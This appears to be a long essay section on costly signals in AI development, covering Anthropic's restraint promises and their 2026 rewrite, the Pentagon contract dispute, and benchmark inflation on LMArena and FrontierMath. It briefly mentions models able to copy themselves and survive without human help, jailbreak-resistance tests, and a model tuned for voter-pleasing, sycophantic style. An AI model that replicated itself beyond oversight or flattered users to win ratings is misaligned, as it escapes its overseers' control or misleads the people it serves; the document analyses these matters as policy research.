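Most of these models have two competitors making one decision with no shared history, whereas real developers meet the same rivals every few months. A laboratory that exaggerated its last hazard will have trouble being believed about the next one, and one whose warnings always come with a product launch may be trusted less. The models also include very few audiences. Ding's model includes defenders and a rival, but represents investors, recruits and regulators only as part of a fixed reward. In practice, that reward probably grows with how advanced the laboratory seems, which would make advanced laboratories more willing to warn and could cancel the reluctance that drives Ding's main results.

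Ding also assumes that the warning contains no direct information about performance. Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning about Mythos Preview, so OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the existence of the hazard. Such combined announcements are common, and they weaken the case for attributing a rival's reaction to the warning. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including theirs.

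The events of 2026 show how hard the reaction is to measure. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave security specialists access to its models. The timing suggests a response, but the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders access isn't the same as speeding up research. OpenAI has said it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is clearer evidence of pursuit, but it followed news of progress rather than a safety warning.

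A proper test would need dates from inside the companies. Ding suggests comparing what a rival did after a warning with its existing schedule for training runs and computing power. Researchers would also have to distinguish faster capability research from defensive measures. Companies rarely publish such schedules, but an auditor or regulator could collect them in confidence.

Evidence about silence would be even more useful. If a regulator held a complete log of what laboratories found in their tests, researchers could compare the hazards that laboratories announced with those they kept to themselves, and see whether the more advanced laboratories do stay silent more often. A law that made publication compulsory would also help test the model. In Ding's example, 70% of compulsory hazard reports come from an advanced laboratory, and the rival always speeds up in response. For voluntary reports,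 60% come from an advanced laboratory, and the rival speeds up after 61% of them. If a country made publication compulsory and rivals didn't speed up after a larger share of reports, that would count against the model, unless the rule had also led laboratories to stop looking for hazards they would have to disclose.

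## Anthropic's promises of restraint, 2022 to 2026

An AI laboratory that wants to ease the race with its competitors has to persuade them that it will hold back, but a reckless laboratory can make the same promises. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees, and presented it as a company that would put safety first. It has since kept a chatbot off the market, promised to stop training models under certain conditions, and refused a demand from the American military. Anthropic gave up much more for some of these acts than for others, and it later withdrew its most ambitious promise.

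### A chatbot that stayed in the laboratory

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. Anthropic said that month in its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

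In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner included a case study of how companies release language models in their CSET report on costly signals. They classed the revenue that Anthropic had given up as an installment cost. In their view, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to lose sales to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model's risks frankly, but they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had drowned out that signal.

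By some estimates ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to own the industry's most famous product. But a sacrifice reveals a company's intentions only to the extent that the company expected it. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't foresee the demand. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up far less than it was, and a young company with little computing power might have waited anyway. Most outsiders also heard about the delay only once Anthropic had a product to sell and could benefit from a reputation for caution. They could at least easily check that Anthropic had been working on a chat assistant before ChatGPT came out, because its researchers had published a paper about training one in April 2022.

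The delay may not have slowed OpenAI. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. If so, Anthropic gave up the advantages of releasing Claude and its rival sped up anyway. It is uncertain how much the rumours mattered, since OpenAI had other competitors to worry about and most of the technology ready. Anthropic still deserves some credit for holding back, because the public launch of ChatGPT hurried the whole industry, while a rumour may have hurried one company.

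### A director's criticism of her own company

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the CSET report appeared. According to The New York Times, Sam Altman complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI while praising a competitor, and told colleagues that it was damaging at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic study of how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies. Altman had reason to worry about her criticism in particular, because directors rarely criticise their own companies in public and listeners take it seriously when one does.

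Senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove Toner. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman instead, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. In a podcast interview the following May, she said that after the report came out Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out, but that the directors had already been discussing his dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The report therefore made an existing quarrel worse but probably didn't cause the dismissal by itself.

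### What supporters thought Anthropic had promised

Many people who cared about AI safety saw the delay as part of a settled rule. They believed Anthropic would build models near the frontier to study them, but would never release anything better than its rivals already offered. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got this impression from talking to Dario Amodei. So did the writer Gwern Branwen, after a conversation in October 2022. Some of Anthropic's employees seem to have told friends much the same.

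The public statements promised less than these impressions suggest. In a 2022 podcast Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations did. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views* that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it hadn't caused the acceleration of late 2022, but added that it had since done a lot to stay on the frontier. None of these statements is a promise never to release the best model. In spring 2023 the press also obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

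In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as better than its peers on most common benchmarks. Critics replied that Anthropic had either exaggerated or advanced the frontier, which it had led people to believe it wouldn't do. The scores better supported the charge of exaggeration, since Opus was only slightly ahead of the original GPT-4 on many tests and behind a newer version on some. But the advertisement showed that Anthropic now wanted customers to think of it as the leader. Later models removed any remaining doubt that Anthropic would advance the frontier. Mythos Preview, for example, was months ahead of the trend in developing exploits.

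Anthropic's intention probably changed after ChatGPT, or was never as firm as its supporters hoped. What investors and supporters heard could just about be reconciled if the company planned to train the best model, sell only the second best, and hold the best in reserve to discourage new competitors, but it would be odd to raise billions of dollars for such a plan. One employee said he had always understood the strategy as a case-by-case judgement about when to release.

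Investors and safety advocates see the same public announcements, but in private conversations a company can give each group a different impression and leave little for anyone to quote later. Some people gave Anthropic money, labour or goodwill partly because they believed it would stay behind the frontier, and Anthropic did little to correct them. Nobody has shown that it planted the belief deliberately, but anyone who relied on it was relying on cheap talk, which did not bind the company.

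### A written promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more definite promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy divides models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as one that killed thousands of people, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and safeguards. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

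Anthropic also said it would test a model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more hardware. It intended the tests to give warning while the model still had a sixfold margin in effective computing power before the real threshold. It promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

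This was an attempt by Anthropic to tie its own hands, and repeating the promise strengthened it. At the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety work fell behind. It repeated the if-then promise to governments at Britain's AI safety summit that autumn. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. After that many repetitions, Anthropic could expect a large audience to notice if it went back on its word.

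However, nobody could take Anthropic to court for breaking the promise. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The 2023 text also allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a catastrophe. The financial preparations could have made the promise more believable, since a company that holds cash for a pause bears part of the cost in advance. But outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was making these preparations.

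The rules became looser in stages. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold margin and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring level-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it applied level-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change and also added some new thresholds. Still, loosening a requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

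The promise did affect what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something like it the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common deadline. He has an interest in saying so, but the filters for such requests exist, and customers have complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, so the effort had a real downside for Anthropic.

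### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version sets out measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay, but only for as long as it keeps the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their precautions before going ahead.

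In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. It kept the level-3 safeguards already in place.

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but such ambiguous evidence did not persuade them. The US government had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide the protections needed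 at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the necessary protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would amount to a pause. He also thought that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look like it was raising a false alarm.

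An example shows why a company might keep such a promise for two years and then withdraw it. Suppose that breaking the promise would do the company 10 units of harm through lost trust. It will meet the promise's conditions if they do 5 units of harm, and abandon them if they require a pause that does 100. Anthropic adopted the level-3 safeguards, which it said came at "reasonable costs", and gave up the promise when the expected costs rose. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The board was supposed to make the policy harder to change, but it did not block this change.

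Karnofsky's best argument is that if admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong motive to conclude that it hasn't. This is a defect in any promise that depends on the company's own measurements, but letting outsiders decide when a model has crossed the threshold could also fix it. Anthropic's new policy requires external review of some risk reports, though only under narrow conditions.

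### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky says that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, and that people were wrong to see it as "binding ourselves to the mast". He admits that the company was responsible for that impression. The essayist Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

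The 2023 text supports parts of both accounts. Anthropic followed the procedure it had set out, announced the change openly, and made it before the old rules would have required a pause, which is different from secretly breaking a promise. But in 2023 it had also told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, and a substantial loosening only in an emergency that Anthropic doesn't claim has happened. Ordinary competition from other American companies was the most foreseeable reason for wanting to loosen the rules, so a promise that gave way to it was worth much less than it seemed.

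One dispute is over whether the inventors of such policies meant developers to pause even when their competitors did not. METR, the research group that developed the policies with Karnofsky, wrote in 2023 that a developer might keep going if others were scaling dangerously and it had exhausted the alternatives. A reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed instead to a 2024 paper by Karnofsky that included the idea of delaying development "if needed", and thought it would be strange if this meant, without saying so, "unless other groups are not also delaying". A careful reader could have found the exception in METR's 2023 article, but Anthropic's own policy that year allowed one only in an extreme emergency.

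Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A reader of the discussion in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had predicted this. The question is fair, because a critic who expects every promise to fail will be right about some of them, and only a record of specific predictions can show whether he predicts better than chance.

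In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give the policy a mixed review. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also think the roadmap and risk reports are valuable, though Anthropic will largely be assessing itself. Their main concern is that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a report disclosing such risks will attract less attention than a pause would have. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because it would have required such a large sacrifice.

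Williams and Freund are right about sincerity here, but Karnofsky may still be right about persuasion. A company that stops work at enormous cost proves that it is worried, but not that the worry is justified. A government that saw only ambiguous test results might conclude that the company had misjudged them.

The penalty for withdrawing the promise was mild. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and the press criticized the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, so the main competitors were unlikely to shame Anthropic for its decision. No regulator could punish it for changing a voluntary policy. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the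 policy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to make sure that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Many people criticised the clause, but few had noticed the similar one that Williams and Freund describe, which Anthropic had put in a footnote six months earlier.

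| Policy | What the company does by default | What changes if a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pauses if safeguards aren't ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pauses if safeguards aren't ready | It may lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Puts safeguards in place before releasing a high-risk model | It may adjust them after a public explanation |
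| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keeps existing safeguards and publishes its goals and risks | It delays only while it has a significant lead |

A conditional promise is easier to believe than an absolute one, because the company isn't offering to sacrifice its own position while its rivals carry on. It also protects the public less. If every developer's promise has such a condition, one careless release can excuse all the others from keeping theirs. Each company also judges for itself whether its rivals are careless, even though it has a stake in the answer.

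### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic was meanwhile defending a different promise, that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept these two bans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new scaling policy, he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the wording, but Anthropic refused on 26 February.

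President Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's account, adds that the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

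The contract was small compared with Anthropic's total sales, which were running at billions of dollars a year. The label was more dangerous because it also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and other customers might avoid a company that the government called a security risk. *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the label was likely to affect its revenue and investors. A company asking a judge for urgent help has reason to stress its losses, so this claim doesn't measure them. Hours after the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

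But the refusal also made Anthropic popular. CNBC reported that Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, endorsed much of the company's account. She suspended one of the government's two designations and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for the company's criticism of the government in the press, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

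The other designation rests on a different law, and in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., left it in force while considering the case. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The loss was substantial, but much less than a complete ban.

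### One refusal, two opposite readings

The government argued that the refusal was evidence of how Anthropic would behave in future. At a hearing in May, its lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said that the real issue was trust. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied there that a department which distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Dunbar's point is a strong argument against the label, but Swingle's inference was reasonable as far as it went. A company that gives up a contract over two uses of its product is more likely than most to object to a third, which made Anthropic a less attractive supplier to an army even though the same willingness to refuse reassured some of its customers.

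The judges disagreed in much the same way. In August Lin issued a final ruling against the designation challenged in her court. She wrote that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent of Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

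On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. If it does, the refusal may end up doing Anthropic less harm.

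### A sacrifice that also attracts customers

If refusing the Pentagon won Anthropic customers, the refusal may have been just good marketing, depending on what Anthropic expected when it made the decision. Suppose refusal costs any company 20 in military business, and a company that sincerely cares about the limits puts the value of keeping them at 15. Each company also expects some gain from new customers and recruits.

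| Expected gain from customers and recruits | Company that cares about the limits | Company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 | Accepts the demand | Accepts the demand |
| Between 5 and 20 | Refuses | Accepts the demand |
| More than 20 | Refuses | Refuses |

In the middle row, refusal distinguishes the two kinds of company even though it brings in customers. It doesn't in the bottom row, because a cynical company would refuse too. A sender can therefore recover some of the cost of a costly signal without making it uninformative, as long as an insincere sender wouldn't expect a net gain.

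Anthropic's position in late February looks more like the middle row than the bottom one. The government was willing to carry out its threat, and Anthropic could hardly count on a surge of downloads to make up for the loss. It also kept to its position through months of litigation, after the burst of publicity had passed. This makes the refusal better evidence of sincerity than the delayed release of Claude, which led to losses nobody foresaw, or the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before keeping it required any sacrifice. A sceptic could answer that giving in would have hurt Anthropic even more, because many of its staff had joined for its principles. That may be true, but it would mean that Anthropic's public stance had made it harder to back down, so outsiders would still have grounds to expect it to hold firm in a similar dispute.

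The refusal is evidence about these two limits, not about Anthropic's caution in general. The limits were narrow and written into a contract, so everyone could see whether Anthropic kept them, and the likely loss from keeping them was large but bounded. The pause would have depended on disputed tests and could have lost the company its place in the AI race. The stand against the Pentagon did not prove that Anthropic would also stop training a dangerous model, and what the company published on the day Hegseth met Amodei was evidence that it might not.

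The next refusal will send a different signal from Anthropic's. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that some experts saw the directive as a response to this dispute. A company that insists on limits now knows it may lose business across the government, which makes insisting a stronger signal. But it also knows how Anthropic's app fared in the week after the refusal, and a company with many consumers and few federal contracts might refuse solely in the hope of a similar result.

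## Benchmark scores as advertisements: Llama 4 and FrontierMath

Anthropic's promise to pause concerned future conduct, so nobody could check it when the company made it. A benchmark score describes how a model that already exists performed on a standard set of tasks used to compare models. Developers put their best scores in launch announcements because few customers have time to try a dozen models on their own work, and few investors can judge the research behind the models.

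A high score is informative because good models earn one more easily than mediocre ones, just as able workers earn degrees more easily in Spence's model of the job market. Preparing for the test can remove this difference. Suppose a good model would score 80 without preparation and a mediocre one 60. Preparation adds 5 points to the good model, which had few mistakes left to correct, and 25 to the mediocre one. If both developers prepare, both models score 85 and customers can't tell them apart. Neither developer can safely stop, because its model would then score lower than the other, even if it were the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

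### Meta's entry on LMArena

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena in 2023, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena then rates every model so that the gaps between ratings fit the votes as closely as possible. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties. This method, called a Bradley-Terry model, gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and it can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

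Developers can't train a model to memorise the answers, because users keep asking new questions, but they can train it to please voters. In a 2026 discussion of such leaderboards, *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that they measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences.

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. An entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was a separate version of Maverick that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" (quoted by AiNews), but many users assumed it was the public model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

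LMArena published more than 2,000 of the Llama 4 entry's contests so people could see what voters had liked. The Decoder (2025) found that the entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta said it experimented with many versions of its models, and Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating the scores. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the free model. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and it changed its rules.

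The votes were real, and Meta may not have said anything false. It misled people by giving the entry almost the same name as a product that behaved differently. Anyone could download the released Maverick and compare it, so the false impression lasted only a few days and left Meta with a worse reputation than an honest entry would have.

### Picking the best of 27 versions

Singh and colleagues then showed that Meta had tested many other versions privately. They combined records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, and collected another 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Developers could withdraw a version without publishing its score.

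Most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began investigating because they thought LMArena was showing their model to too few users. Their stake in the leaderboard is a reason to check the claims, but much of the evidence consists of counts that LMArena was well placed to correct.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result. Suppose a developer enters several identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200. By chance, some copies will score above 1,200 and some below, with a typical error of about 20 points if each copy receives 300 votes and about 6 points if each receives 3,000.

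| Copies tested | Average best score, 300 votes each | Average best score, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,211 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,231 | 1,210 |
| 27 | 1,240 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 1,245 | 1,214 |

A developer that tests 27 copies of a model, with 3,000 votes each, and publishes the highest scorer gains about 13 points from luck, equivalent to a 52% win rate against an equal model. If the published copy then collects another 3,000 votes, the inflation halves, because only the first 3,000 affected which copy was chosen.

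LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had claimed much larger gains, roughly 100 points from ten versions in their summary of the findings and 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that these results depend entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. It adds that a developer who picks a truly better version is using the leaderboard properly.

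The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Given the margins of error, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four, so LMArena was right to call it noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

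LMArena therefore has the stronger argument about luck, but the main problem with Maverick was that voters can reward style as well as usefulness. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been equally useful and had differed only in how much voters enjoyed their style, with a typical spread of 20 points. The version with the most popular style would have rated about 40 points above the average, and its lead would have held up under new votes. The Decoder quotes LMArena's reply that helping developers to fit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is true for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot, but the ranking is less informative for a company that wants its invoices processed correctly.

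To test how much training for the Arena helps with other tasks, Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and raised the share from Arena conversations from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while their performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. The result still shows that a developer can double a model's ArenaHard score without making it much better at the other tasks tested.

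Developers with more Arena data can prepare more thoroughly. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of contests, but no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena responded that it shows the best models more often because users enjoy them, and that it lets any developer test as many versions as its system can handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

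In May 2025 LMArena revised its policy. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena now marks the published score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. It also promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking. Singh and colleagues had asked it to go further by limiting developers to perhaps three private versions at a time and publishing every score. Under the revised policy LMArena still gives the results of private tests only to the developer, so a reader who sees a high score doesn't know how many other versions scored lower.

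### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of advanced mathematics with unpublished problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email, in case a developer got hold of them. Most of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would receive most of the solutions.

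Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a final set of 50, which Epoch AI was still completing for independent testing. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, and OpenAI's permission to reveal who had funded them.

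The public learned of this in stages. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth thanked the company for its support and appeared on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3 and a record score on the test. In January a contractor revealed more in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was involved.

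OpenAI benefited a good deal from FrontierMath's apparent independence. The Decoder shows a bar chart from OpenAI's marketing in which o3 scores 25.2% and the previous best model 2.0%. Readers who believed that no developer had seen the problems would have taken this as strong evidence of progress, but they would have wanted an outside test first if they had known that OpenAI owned the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January that he thought the score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until his team had run its own evaluation.

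Epoch AI published that test on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The public model scored about 10%. OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a lot of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's published results had also included a lower figure. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since made the model faster and cheaper to run, Candid.Technology reports. Epoch AI also used a newer set of problems, which makes the two figures harder to compare.

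The 25% may therefore have been accurate, but like Maverick's second place, it described something customers could not get. Many people probably remembered the number but not the remark about computing power.

The scores do little to support the more serious suspicion that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. A model that had memorised solutions wouldn't need much computing power to repeat them, yet o3 seems to have done much worse with less computing power. Privileged access could have helped in a subtler way, because, as several commenters on the contractor's post pointed out, a developer with the problems can test small experimental models on them every day and keep whatever changes raise the score. This would not break any promise about training, and OpenAI's competitors could not do the same.

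### What the scores meant by 2026

Later models have scored far higher than o3's 25%. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of Tier 4 and 87% on the three easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

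Epoch AI ran the June tests itself, using the same software for every model. Anthropic had no access to OpenAI's solutions, yet its model beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the hardest problems. Access was not necessary for a high score, and any advantage it gave OpenAI was smaller than the whole industry's progress in 18 months. The December 2024 chart overstated what o3's buyers would get, but later results showed that it was not just hype about AI and mathematics.

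The funding is now easier to discover. Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's results with a note that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

The best FrontierMath scores are now close to the maximum, as scores were on the older security tests that didn't show Mythos Preview's lead. Epoch AI has since introduced a harder test, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. No sponsor can own the answers, because nobody has found them yet. A computer can check any proof a model produces. Every model also has the same fixed budget, so a developer can't quote a result that depended on spending far more than a customer would.

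### Safety scores that improve by themselves

A developer can also advertise a model's safety with a benchmark. The score should show that the developer has worked on safety, but it may only show that the model is bigger. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this is. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, and measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

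| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions, which researchers use to study the supervision of advanced AI | 78% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
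| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
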